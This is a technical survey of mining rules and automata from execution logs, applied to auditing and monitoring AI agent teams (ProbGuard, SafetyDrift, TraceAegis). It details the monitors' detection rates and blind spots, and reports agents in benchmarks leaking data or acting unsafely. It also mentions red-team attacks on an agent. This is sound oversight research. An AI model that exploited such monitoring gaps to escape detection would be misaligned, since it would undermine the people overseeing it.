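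The same reasoning applies to the rule "fail is never followed by merge". If the TestRunner sends only "tests finished" whether the tests pass or fail, the Committer can't use that message to enforce the rule. For language models, though, the check may discard too many rules, because it assumes that two processes with the same recorded events are in the same state. An agent reads the whole text of a message, so two messages with the same label can lead it to different decisions.

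### The cost of counting

For a run with V events and E arrows, the counting method takes time proportional to E × V. It follows each arrow once per sweep, and at each arrow it may have to combine two lists of up to V events each.

Checking never-concurrent takes most of that computation. The other four rules depend only on whether at least one event of some type came earlier or later, so each event could carry a list of types. Never-concurrent depends on every pair of events. If two of three passes came before a merge, a list of types would contain "pass" once and would not show that the third pass didn't come before it. Beschastnikh and colleagues therefore also offer a faster version that leaves out never-concurrent and tracks only types. Its running time is proportional to E × T, where T is the number of event types in the run. With 1,500 arrows, 1,000 events and 40 types, the bound for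 one sweep falls from 1.5 million steps to 60,000.

The extra overhead seems avoidable when a single agent produces all the events of a type. An agent's events form a sequence, so if its third pass came before a merge, its first two did as well. The program could then store the number of earlier passes instead of listing each one, and combine two sets of counts by taking the larger count for each type. This does not work for a label such as "Checker passes" that several agents share.

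A third method first works out whether either event in each pair comes before the other, then reads the rules from the result. The paper's implementation uses the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of events.

Beschastnikh and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated logs. The standard log had 30 hosts, 50 event types per host, 1,000 events per run and 50 runs. For each event, the simulator chose the host and the type at random. The event sent a message to another random host with probability 0.3 and received a waiting message, if there was one, with probability 0.4. The researchers varied the run length and the numbers of runs, hosts and event types, one at a time. They ran each method five times and took the median.

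The version without the never-concurrent rule was the fastest in all four comparisons. Of the two methods that mine all five rules, the counting method was slower than the Floyd–Warshall method when the researchers varied the length or number of runs, and faster when they varied the number of hosts or event types. All the times shown were under 15 minutes on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory.

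These experiments only measure speed. The simulated events were random, so the mined rules could not be judged against any intended behaviour. The logs were also quite different from those of AI agents, with 1,500 event types and only 1,000 events per run, so each type occurred less than once per run on average. The agent datasets in *Automata from Agent Traces* have far fewer labels, which should make counting by type especially fast. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an auditor.

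### One ticket and two buyers

The example of two clients competing for one plane ticket illustrates the rules. In three of its five runs, both clients search and then try to buy the ticket. In another, neither tries to buy it. In the remaining run, the first client buys it before the second searches.

Many of the mined rules make sense. A client buys only after the server has announced an available ticket, no client tries to buy after a "sold out" message, and the two clients' searches are always concurrent. Beschastnikh and colleagues mark three rules as false positives, and their slides label such rules "over-fit". Two are the rule about "sold out" described earlier, once for each client, and the third is that the two clients' purchase requests are always concurrent.

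The third rule is less clearly false than the other two. The paper's text presents it as a less obvious finding about the system, although the figure marks it as a false positive. With one ticket, the rule should always hold as long as clients stop trying once the server reports that the ticket is gone. Information about one client's purchase could reach the other only through the server, which would by then be reporting that it had sold out. With two tickets, the first client could buy one, and the second could then search, find one left, and buy it. The rule is therefore true of this setup but not of the ticket program in general. An auditor can face the same problem if, for example, all the recorded runs of a team used a single test server.

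Beschastnikh and colleagues suggest that a developer who sees a false rule should write more varied tests and mine again. An auditor who has only the logs and can't run the system has to ask for more runs.

Beschastnikh and colleagues say they did not evaluate the "fundamental assumption" that such rules help developers. In the extended version, they add that the rules had improved their own intuition about example logs, but that more study was needed. Beschastnikh reports in his later dissertation that developers found his tools' models useful for identifying bugs. Those models are diagrams of a system's behaviour, not lists of rules, and Dynoptic uses only the three ordering rules to build them. The experiments therefore give little evidence about the two concurrency rules, which are particularly relevant to agents that work in parallel.

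### Miners that accept any template

Five relationships between pairs of events can't express everything an auditor might want to find. Suppose the TestRunner fails a patch, somebody fixes it, the TestRunner passes it, and the Committer merges it. This run is acceptable, but it breaks the rule "fail is never followed by merge". If the TestRunner instead passes the patch, then fails it, and the Committer still merges it, the run satisfies "pass always precedes merge" even though a failing patch was merged. The auditor needs a rule that relates all three events: after a failure, no merge may happen until there is a new pass.

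Texada is a miner that can look for rules of this kind. The user gives it a template in the notation of linear temporal logic. As Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, explain, the template can have any form that the notation allows, and 67 templates come with the tool. The notation uses these operators:

- G(p) means that p holds at every point from now on.
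- F(p) means that p holds now or at some later point.
- X(p) means that p holds at the next point.
- p W q means that p holds until q occurs, or forever if q never occurs.

In this notation, "x is always followed by y" is G(x → XF y), and "x always precedes y" is ¬y W x. The three-part rule is G(x → (¬y W z)), where x is a failure, y is a merge and z is a pass. Texada tries every combination of event types from the log in place of the variables and keeps the resulting rules that hold in every trace.

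Lemieux and Beschastnikh demonstrated Texada on a stack, a data structure in which a program can only add or remove items at the top, using 87 traces with 8,211 events of seven types. Texada found that the program always called the remove operation before it first added anything, which was surprising because the stack might have been empty. They then tried the template "x is immediately followed by y", which isn't among the five relationships, and found that a check for an empty stack came directly after every removal. This suggested that the code guards against removing from an empty stack.

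Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh estimate in *General LTL Specification Mining* that a template with M variables has about N^M combinations for N event types. With 42 event types, that is about 1,800 combinations for two variables, 74,000 for three and 3.1 million for four.

For small templates, the extra time is modest. Lemieux and colleagues compared Texada with Perracotta, an older miner limited to a few fixed patterns, on logs of 20 traces with 10,000 events each. With 120 event types, Perracotta took 0.85 seconds and Texada 2.42. With 260 types, Perracotta took 1.42 seconds and Texada 10.21. A general miner can also be faster than a specialised one. On a log with 980 event types, Texada found always-followed-by, never-followed-by and always-precedes rules in 59 seconds, while Synoptic's miner, which was built to find those three, took 69.

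A more serious problem for multi-agent systems is that Texada loses causal order. It reads each trace as a single sequence, so it can't distinguish neighbouring events that were ordered by a message from those merely written down one after the other. It has a mode in which several events can share one point in the sequence. Lemieux and Beschastnikh used this mode on the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which five philosophers sit around a table and neighbours share a chopstick. The log recorded every philosopher's state whenever one of them changed. Texada found that neighbours never ate at the same time and that philosophers who weren't neighbours sometimes did. These rules describe overlap, but they don't show whether any message or lock kept the neighbours apart, which a never-concurrent rule would address.

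More templates also mean more rules to examine. Texada can leave out rules that were never tested in the log, such as those whose triggering event didn't occur. This would probably not remove "merge is never followed by fail" from the rules mined from the three-run log, because both merges count as tests of that rule. Lemieux and Beschastnikh say that Texada worked well in their examples because they already had a precise idea of the correct rules they were looking for. They expect that telling correct rules from incorrect ones will be difficult in general, and that many users will need additional filters. An auditor who is new to a system doesn't know which rules to expect, and may do better to start with a few simple templates than with all 67.

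## Rules that hold most of the time

Suppose the Committer waits for the Security report in 199 of 200 runs and merges without it in the other. Because of that one exception, an exact miner reports no rule linking Security reports to merges, so the auditor doesn't get the rule that would have pointed to the bad run.

Logs from language-model agents are likely to contain exceptions to rules that usually hold. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, and recording errors, such as a mislabelled report or a missing message, create further exceptions. Most of the remedies come from work on conventional software, which has the same problem on a smaller scale.

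### Cutting a trace into sub-traces

Yang, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Perracotta*, describe a miner for traces that contain mistakes. It looks for strict alternation between two event types P and S, as when a program acquires a lock and releases it before acquiring it again. This is stricter than always-followed-by, because two P events in a row break it. For each pair of event types, the calculation works like this:

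1. Ignore all other events in the trace.
2. Cut the rest into sub-traces, each with one or more P events followed by one or more S events.
3. Count the sub-traces that contain exactly one P and one S.
4. Divide by the total number of sub-traces. This is the satisfaction rate, and Perracotta reports the pair if the rate reaches a threshold that the user has set.

In the paper's example, P and S alternate n times and then three P events occur with no S after them. The sub-traces are PS, PS, …, PS, PPP. The first n fit the pattern and the last doesn't, so the rate is n/(n+1), which is 0.90 for n = 9 and 0.99 for n = 99. An exact miner would reject the pair for any n.

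The three unmatched events count as one failure, as would a hundred. Yang and colleagues accept this because the measure worked well enough for finding useful rules, but it suits auditing less well. If P is an assignment and S a security clearance, three patches went without a clearance. Counting each of them as a failure gives n/(n+3), or 0.75 for n = 9.

The totals that Beschastnikh and colleagues' method collects are enough to calculate a rule's support and satisfaction rate. Support is the number of recorded occasions on which the rule could have failed, and the satisfaction rate is the share of those occasions on which it held.

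| Rule | Support | Occasions on which it held |
|---|---|---|
| A is always followed by B | n(A) | later(A,B) |
| A is never followed by B | n(A) | n(A) − later(A,B) |
| A always precedes B | n(B) | earlier(A,B) |
| A and B are always concurrent | possible(A,B) | possible(A,B) − ordered(A,B) − ordered(B,A) |
| A and B are never concurrent | possible(A,B) | ordered(A,B) + ordered(B,A) |

In the three-run log of the code-review team, "clear is always followed by merge" has a support of 3 and a satisfaction rate of 2/3.

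### Thresholds in practice

Yang and colleagues tried Perracotta on three systems. The smallest was Daisy, a toy file system, where they set the threshold at 0.70. Perracotta found 70 rules among 40 event types, and 18 held without exception. One rule, that the lock manager alternates between acquiring and releasing, had a rate of 0.86. When they split the trace by lock, the rate rose to 1.00. The exceptions had come from mixing several locks in one sequence, not from a fault in the program. An auditor who sees a rate of 0.86 should therefore first check whether the log mixes several patches or versions.

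Splitting a log hides rules that connect its parts. Yang and colleagues lost a rule linking two different objects this way. Splitting a multi-agent log by patch keeps the rules between agents, every one of which would be lost if the log were split by agent.

The experiment on JBoss, a server for Java applications, used a threshold of 0.90. The longest chain of rules almost matched a diagram in the official specification. One link was missing because a program that enlists a resource may then either delist it or commit it, so neither step always follows. Similarly, in the code-review team, a clearance can lead to a merge or a rejection. A lower threshold might accept the rule "clear is always followed by merge", but the rule would still be wrong.

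The largest test was on the Windows kernel, where Yang and colleagues recorded 5.8 million events while running ordinary applications. At a threshold of 0.90, Perracotta returned 7,611 rules. Two filters cut these to 142, which the researchers read one by one. They judged 56 to be useful, all about locks or allocating and freeing resources. Of the 20 rules they print as a sample, ten held every time. The other ten had rates between 0.954 and 0.993, so an exact miner would have missed them.

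Yang and colleagues also plotted how many candidates remain at each threshold for JBoss and Windows. The plot shows how quickly the list shrinks, but not how many useful rules are lost. They had no practical way to examine all 7,611 Windows rules, so 0.90 is only known to have given them a readable list with good rules in it, and it may be a poor setting for agents.

Perracotta found four of the 16 rules that Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks, the one outside list available for comparison with the Windows rules. It missed seven because the relevant events never occurred in the traces and five because alternation can't express them, so no threshold would have recovered any of the twelve.

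Yang and colleagues also gave ten of the mined rules to ESP, a tool that checks a program's code against a rule. ESP found an error path in the NTFS file system that acquired a lock twice without releasing it in between, which could freeze the computer. The Windows team confirmed the bug and fixed it. Finding the bug required searching the code, and going through ESP's results took about a day per rule. A language-model agent has no comparable code to search, because the model makes its decisions while it runs.

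### Three out of three

A high satisfaction rate means little when a rule's support, the number of occasions on which it applied, is small. A rule that held on 3 of 3 occasions has a perfect rate, but a rule with a true rate of only 37% would hold 3 times out of 3 one time in twenty. A rule that held on 97 of 100 occasions has a lower observed rate but is much better established, because by the same one-in-twenty standard its true rate is at least 92%.

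The problem grows with the number of candidates. Always-followed-by, never-followed-by and always-precedes each apply to ordered pairs of event types, which gives 3k(k−1) candidates for k types. The two concurrency rules don't depend on order, so they add k(k−1)/2 each. The total is 4k(k−1), or 9,800 candidates for 50 event types.

Suppose 80% of all runs end in a merge. A merge then follows almost any early event 80% of the time, even if the two are unrelated. If Security asks the Orchestrator a question in three runs, the chance that all three end in a merge is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so the miner is slightly more likely than not to report that a merge always follows a question from Security. If 500 of the 9,800 candidates were like this one, the miner would report about 256 of them.

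Tolerating exceptions makes chance rules more common, unless the miner also demands more support. This is the probability that a miner reports such a rule when the true rate is 80% and the occasions are independent:

| Support | No exceptions allowed | Threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 51% |
| 10 | 11% | 38% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 0.6% |

### Shortening the list

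The simplest remedy is to require a minimum support. For Daisy and JBoss, Yang and colleagues ignored any event type that occurred fewer than ten times. *Mining temporal rules for software maintenance* (Lo, Khoo and Liu, 2008) defines support as the number of traces in which the first part of the rule occurs, however often it occurs in each. Counting this way is useful for agents because if the TestRunner gets stuck in a loop and repeats a test 40 times, the log gains 40 occasions from a single run. An auditor can require a minimum number of both occasions and runs. Some real safeguards, such as an approval step for rare and dangerous actions, will fall below the minimum, so the auditor should keep those candidates on a separate list.

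Testing whether a rule holds more often than it would by chance requires a base rate. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues, 2023) uses one in a measure called lift, which divides the satisfaction rate by the share of all events for which the second half of the rule is true. In one of the paper's example traces, event *a* comes first, so the rule that *c* never occurs without an earlier *a* holds every time. But every other event after *a* also has an earlier *a*, so the lift is 1 and the rule doesn't distinguish *c* from those events. "Assign always precedes merge" is similarly uninformative about merges if every run starts with the assignment.

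The test also has to allow for the number of candidates. The usual conservative correction divides 0.05 by that number, here 9,800, and requires each rule to pass at the resulting level, which keeps the chance of even one false rule below 5%. A rule without exceptions then needs a support of 55 if the base rate is 80%, or 18 if it is 50%. These figures assume that occasions are independent, but repeated steps in one run are not.

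Many of the remaining rules follow from others. If assign always precedes pass and pass always precedes merge, then assign always precedes merge, and the miner can leave out the third rule. This reasoning fails once rules have exceptions. Suppose each assignment has at most one pass, 90% of assignments lead to a pass, and 90% of passes lead to a merge. The share of assignments that lead to a merge can be as low as 81%, so the first two rules meet a threshold of 0.90 but the third may not.

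Lo and colleagues handle this by removing a rule only if a longer rule contains it and has the same support and the same satisfaction rate (which they call confidence). In their cash machine example, one rule is that after the machine accepts a card, the customer enters a PIN, the machine displays a goodbye message and then ejects the card. Four shorter rules, such as "accept card is followed by enter PIN", are removed if their support and confidence match those of the longer rule. On standard test data, this reduced the number of rules by a factor of up to 8,500. The list can still be long. From 28 traces of JBoss's transaction component with 64 event types, they got 182 rules, even though they required support of at least 25 traces and confidence of at least 90%.

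The two filters that worked well on Windows are harder to transfer. One removes a rule if its first function calls its second, directly or through other functions, because such a rule only describes how the code is built. The other keeps rules whose two functions have similar names. "ExAcquireFastMutexUnsafe" and "ExReleaseFastMutexUnsafe" share four of their five words, so they score 0.8, above the cutoff of 0.5. Used alone, the name filter cut the Windows list from 7,611 rules to 185. But Yang and colleagues found it of little use on Daisy and JBoss. It would also delete the code-review team's most important rule, because "TestRunner passes" and "Committer merges" share no words.

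Auditors need an order in which to read the remaining rules. Lo and colleagues sort by support and satisfaction rate, and put rules whose events rarely repeat first. Auditors can also sort by the lowest true satisfaction rate that is still plausible given the support. A rule that held in 97 of 100 cases (lowest plausible rate 92%) ranks just ahead of one that held in 30 of 30 (90%) and far ahead of one that held in 3 of 3 (37%).

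Averaging the rates at which rules hold is a bad way to summarise a system. Cecconi and colleagues give the example of one rule that held on all 100 occasions and another that held on one of two. The average rate is 75%, although a rule was broken on only one of the 102 occasions.

### Looking for the exceptions

Perracotta tolerates exceptions to recover the rule, while *Finding Almost-Invariants in Distributed Systems* (Yabandeh, Anand and colleagues, 2011) uses them to find bugs. The paper's tool, Avenger, generates many possible properties, checks them against traces, and shows the developer only a few. It favours "almost-invariants", properties that hold in all but a few cases, because a property that always held can't reveal a bug in the recorded runs, and one that fails 40% of the time was probably never intended. In tests on implementations of three network protocols (BGP, RandTree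 and Chord), the almost-invariants helped reveal programming errors.

An auditor can rank mined rules the same way, putting those that hold just under 100% of the time at the top. The rule that the Committer broke by skipping the Security report once in 200 runs would then appear near the top, with a rate of 99.5% and one run to inspect.

Finding the exact step that went wrong can take more than a count. Reger, Barringer and Rydeheard (2015), in *Automata-based Pattern Mining from Imperfect Traces*, count how many events one would have to insert, delete or replace to make a trace fit a pattern. Take a pattern in which a program opens a file, uses it any number of times and closes it, and this trace:

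open, use, use, close, use, close, open, use, close

An "open" is missing before the third "use". A miner that restarts the pattern after each failure would fail again on the next event. The edit count is only 1, and the edit marks where the step is missing. The edit can't show whether the program skipped the step or the recorder failed to log it.

The method is more a proposal than a finished tool. Reger and colleagues generated traces from a known specification, added random errors and measured the accuracy of the mined patterns. Average accuracy was 0.25 or less in all but one setting, partly because the method returned so many combined patterns. The method also treats each trace as a single sequence, so it would need changes to handle causally ordered events.

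Both ways of using exceptions depend on most of the recorded behaviour being correct, as does Ammons and colleagues' miner. Yang and Evans state this assumption openly in *Automatic Inference and Effective Application of Temporal Specifications*, and Lo and colleagues add that if a program does one thing 99% of the time and the opposite 1% of the time, the 1% is likely to be a bug. If a new team of agents breaks a procedure in the same way in 99% of its runs, the miner will instead flag the few runs in which the agents followed it.

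### Rules with a probability attached

In *Trace-to-Logic Assurance for Agentic AI*, Paduraru, Macovei and Stefanescu (2026) mine probabilistic rules, which allow exceptions, from records of AI agent systems. The records are message-action traces, a format Paduraru had proposed with other colleagues.

A probabilistic rule generally includes a rate, for example "Security clears 95% of the patches assigned to it". A single uncleared patch doesn't contradict this rule, so the auditor has to compare rates. In 40 new assignments, the rule predicts two exceptions on average. If the assignments are independent, six or more exceptions would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so that many would be a good reason to look closer.

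A stable overall rate can hide a problem. Security might clear every ordinary patch but only half of those that change the login code. If one patch in ten changes the login code, the overall rate is 95%. Before accepting the exceptions as noise, the auditor should check whether they cluster by type of task.

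## State machines and Markov chains learned from agent logs

Rules about pairs of events describe only a small part of a run. "Pass always precedes merge" doesn't show what the agents do after a failed test, how often they go back a step, or how their runs usually end. A state machine combines all of this in one model, made of states joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for an event type, and a run is a path along the arrows. A Markov chain adds a probability to each arrow, so an auditor can also estimate how likely a run is to go wrong from its current state.

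### State machines that obey mined rules

The main difficulty is deciding which moments in different runs count as the same state. Suppose the code-review team's log contains many copies of three runs, each written as a single sequence:

- assign, pass, clear, merge
- assign, clear, pass, merge
- assign, fail, clear, reject

The simplest model has one state per event type. A merge, a pass or a rejection can follow any clearance, because each of them followed a clearance somewhere in the log. The model therefore allows a run that never happened (assign, fail, clear, merge), in which each transition appears in the log but the patch is merged without passing a test.

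Synoptic, a tool that Beschastnikh and others built for conventional software, uses mined rules to remove such paths. It starts with the simple model and checks it against the always-followed-by, never-followed-by and always-precedes rules mined from the same log. The invented run breaks the rule "pass always precedes merge", so Synoptic splits the "clear" state until a clearance after a failed test can lead only to a rejection. It keeps splitting states until the model satisfies every mined rule, then recombines states where doing so breaks no rule.

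CSight, which continues the work on Dynoptic, does the same for communicating processes. It learns a separate state machine for each process, connects the machines with queues of messages in transit, and refines them until together they satisfy the mined rules. This suits a team of agents well, because concurrent events don't have to be put in a sequence. But both tools make the model satisfy every mined rule, so a false rule removes possible behaviour from the model.

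### Building an automaton from agent runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* uses the simple model without refining it. The labels come from fixed rules, whereas ATLAS uses a language model to label events. The program then builds the automaton (another word for a state machine) as follows:

1. It arranges the runs in a prefix tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their labels agree. The three example runs share the node "assign" and then separate, which gives ten nodes and a root. The tree allows only the recorded runs and their beginnings.
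2. It merges all nodes that the same label leads to. The three "clear" nodes become one state, and the tree shrinks to six states and a start state. Loops can now appear, such as pass, clear, pass.
3. It drops most transitions that occurred only once in the log.

The automaton always has one state per label plus the start state, which gives between 7 and 43 states for the paper's twelve datasets. It is small because of the labelling, so its size doesn't show that the agents behave simply. The automaton is in effect a table of which label can follow which, an old construction from business process analysis, as the paper acknowledges.

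A small model has the practical advantage that each state collects many observations. On the runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, merging states by last label gives a model with 25 states. RPNI, an older algorithm, still had 59,510 states on those runs when it reached a two-minute time limit. It needs examples of forbidden runs to decide which states it may merge, and logs contain no such examples.

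Replay fitness measures how well an automaton fits a run. If the run has T events and the automaton has a matching arrow for k of them, then

fitness = k / T.

The sequence "assign, merge" has a fitness of 1/2 in the example because the "assign" state has no outgoing arrow for a merge. On runs not used to build the automata, average fitness was at least 0.997 for every dataset. The automata also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs in the datasets tested this way.

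They were worse at detecting a missing step, a fault auditors often look for. When the researchers deleted a single event from a run, the automaton detected the change in 98% of cases on one set of coding runs but only 61% on a set of telecom support runs. The invented run that merges a failing patch would have a perfect fitness of 1.

### Predicting which runs fail

The paper also uses the automata to predict failure, and evaluates the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A random predictor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. An AUROC of 0.94 means that the predictor ranks 94% of such pairs correctly, not that it catches 94% of failures.

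| Dataset | Type of task | Runs | States | AUROC on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer support | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop use | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer support | 800 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
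| tau2-bench retail | Customer support | 1,824 | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop use | 2,166 | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding (synthetic) | 500 | 10 | 0.703 |
| Who&When | Teams of agents | 184 | 9 | None (all runs failed) |
| Mind2Web | Web browsing | 500 | 8 | None (no outcome labels) |
| GUI-Odyssey | Phone use | 7,735 | 7 | Not meaningful (last event reveals the outcome) |

The study used 80% of the runs for training and the other 20% for testing. The outcome labels came with the datasets and mostly record whether the agent completed its task. Only ATBench's labels concern safety, so a high score on the other datasets doesn't show that the method can find a run that completed its task by breaking the rules.

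The split also makes the test somewhat easier than it looks. The three tau2-bench datasets contain attempts by four language models at the same tasks, and the researchers shuffled runs rather than tasks, so the predictor was probably trained on other attempts at many of the tasks in its test.

Replay fitness alone scored about 0.50, no better than chance. In the customer support datasets, successful and failed runs produce automata with the same transitions and differ only in how often the agents take each one, so a rule that checks only whether one step can follow another would not distinguish them.

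The predictor instead uses details from each state, such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages were, and how many errors occurred. It also uses the "surprise" of each step, calculated from its estimated probability. For label *a* in state *q*,

P(a | q) = (times *a* followed *q* + 1) / (times any label followed *q* + number of labels),

and the surprise is −log₂ P(a | q). Suppose the log contains 100 clearances, followed by a merge 60 times, a rejection 30 times and a pass 10 times. With six labels, a merge after a clearance has a probability of 61/106 and a surprise of 0.8 bits. A failed test at that point, which never occurred, has a probability of 1/106 and a surprise of 6.7 bits. The predictor uses the run's average and maximum surprise, among other summaries.

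The automaton's own contribution is less clear. On SWE-agent, the automaton scored 0.799, against 0.720 for a predictor that used run length, label variety and the count of each label. The gap narrowed to 0.813 against 0.793 when the researchers also gave the comparison predictor information about transitions and trained both predictors in the same way.

Order seems to matter very little on the telecom data, which gave the best result. A neural network that received only label counts, length and variety scored 0.962 in cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different parts of the training data), and 0.969 with the automaton's features. On eight of nine datasets, the automaton's features scored higher than the same kind of features from Alergia, an algorithm that merges states only if a statistical test finds them similar. This is probably because Alergia's extra states left fewer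 observations in each.

The researchers also tested a simple monitor that stops a run when the agent repeats itself too much. On SWE-agent, where 84.3% of runs failed, it caught 95.5% of the failures, on average about a third of the way through the run, and 85.9% of its warnings were correct. Flagging every run would have been correct almost as often and would have caught every failure. When the monitor required much more repetition before giving a warning, every warning was correct, but it caught only 11.3% of failures.

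### Estimating the chance of staying safe

An automaton whose states are event labels doesn't show which outcomes are dangerous. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an expert adds this information by defining the states and marking the unsafe ones. The expert writes yes-or-no questions about the situation, and each possible set of answers is a state. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.

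ProbGuard counts the transitions between states in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In one example, a robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on in the next step 31 of those times, so the transition has a probability of 16.85%. For language-model agents, ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every transition that an expert considers possible, so that a transition missing from a small log doesn't get a probability of zero.

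The chance of staying safe, p, is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 in a state from which no path leads to an unsafe one. For any other state *s*, it is the average over the possible next states:

p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × p(s′).

Suppose the code-review team is waiting for a test result. At each step, there is a 70% chance that the result arrives and the patch is then safe to merge, a 25% chance that nothing changes, and a 5% chance that the Committer merges without a result. The probability p of staying safe is then given by p = 0.70 + 0.25p, so p is about 0.93. If the auditor wants a warning whenever p falls below 0.95, ProbGuard would warn before anything has gone wrong.

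Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten logic and has no language model. They learned each chain from 30 simulated runs, far fewer than a formal guarantee would need. The simulator and formal versions of traffic laws determined what counted as a violation. In all seven test scenarios, ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation:

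| Warn if the chance of staying safe is below | Average warning time, by scenario | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven scenarios had less than one second of warning. Wang, Wei and colleagues don't describe reserving any driving runs for testing, so these figures may be too favourable.

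The second experiment used a single household agent running GPT-4o-mini, with safety rules based on an existing benchmark. The chains were again learned from 30 recorded runs per task, and the paper describes no separate test tasks. Without monitoring, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent whenever the predicted chance of safety was below 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.60%, but completion fell to 10.42%. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt gave a better balance, with 14.07% unsafe behaviour and 47.74% completion.

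ProbGuard depends heavily on its expert questions. *Automata from Agent Traces* reimplemented it for five single-agent datasets that had no such questions, using the event labels as states. Even with the best of 20 settings for each dataset, ProbGuard's AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72. The paper's own predictor scored between 0.70 and 0.94 on the same held-out runs, although it also had access to message lengths and errors.

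### Risk that builds up over a run

Some violations consist of steps that are harmless on their own. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarise it, and email the summary to someone outside the company. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks three things during a run: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only rise. Twelve fixed rules convert the combination into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

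A Markov chain over these levels gives the probability of a violation within a set number of steps. At the mild level, 13% of steps led directly to a violation, 74% stayed at mild, and another 13% led to elevated, where the next step caused a violation 7% of the time. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that the probability of a violation reaches 46.3% within five steps. They also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs forever without supervision. But the second result follows from their model having no state for finishing a task safely. In their data, only 4% of system administration runs ended in a violation.

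The data came from one agent, running Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori trained the chains on 285 runs and tested them on another 72. The monitor caught 94.7% of violations (36 of 38) and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs (4 of 34). It gave an average of 3.7 steps of warning. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

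Most of this success could come from knowing the type of task. The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four categories, and the categories differ enormously:

| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A monitor that flagged every run in the first two categories, without checking what the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). These figures cover all 357 runs, but the test runs have nearly the same mix. The chains may still help by indicating when to step in, but the detection rate is weak evidence that they capture anything about the agent's behaviour.

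The labels also bias the comparison towards the monitor. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and another language model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. The monitor uses the same procedure to track risk, so it shares any mistakes in the labels. For example, the labels depend on which tool the agent used but not on what it sent, so an email can count as a leak even if the agent removed all the confidential information. A judge that correctly approved that email would be marked wrong.

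### Tool order and argument values

An agent can also call its tools in the usual order but get the content wrong. For example, a medical agent may look up a patient's symptoms and then recommend the wrong department, such as the ear, nose and throat clinic for foot pain. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules about both the order of the tools and the values the agent passes to them.

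TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels, based on normal runs. Looking up symptoms comes first, analysing the patient's description second, and recommending departments third. If some runs recommend orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, TraceAegis puts both tools on the same level. It then splits each run into shorter paths, with one department per path, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each combination of complaints. A language model summarises the values along similar paths into a rule, such as knee or arm pain leading to orthopaedics. A new run must contain only paths seen in normal runs and satisfy the rules about values.

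Liu and colleagues tested two single-agent systems, one for medical triage and one for company purchases. For each, they produced 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs used tools in an unfamiliar order, and the rest used a familiar order but had wrong content. They knew which runs were abnormal because they had created the anomalies. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, which would leave 1,000 normal runs per agent for learning.

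With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal triage runs, and 96.7% of its alarms were correct. DeepSeek-V3 without the learned rules caught 233. Splitting the runs into shorter paths was the most important part of the design. Without it, only 65% of alarms were correct.

A larger share of alarms would be false in normal operation, where anomalies are rare. The triage result implies about 10 false alarms per 300 normal runs. If one run in a hundred were abnormal, 10,000 runs would produce about 96 correct alarms and 330 false ones.

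Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent at a technology company that searches for software vulnerabilities. An internal team attacked the agent in ways that changed its usual sequence of steps, for instance by making it write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such anomalies (94.3%). This detection rate doesn't account for false alarms.

### From one agent to a team

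None of these detection results comes from a team of language-model agents. Who&When is the only multi-agent dataset in the four studies, and all 184 of its runs failed, so it can't be used to test whether a model separates successful runs from failed ones. The automaton learned from it replayed the held-out runs perfectly, but this measure, called fitness, had no predictive value on the datasets where the researchers could test it.

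Teams are also likely to be more difficult, because *Automata from Agent Traces* reads each run as one sequence, in which the order of parallel steps depends on timing. A faster test server could make "pass, clear" the usual order and "clear, pass" a surprising one, even though neither agent behaves differently.

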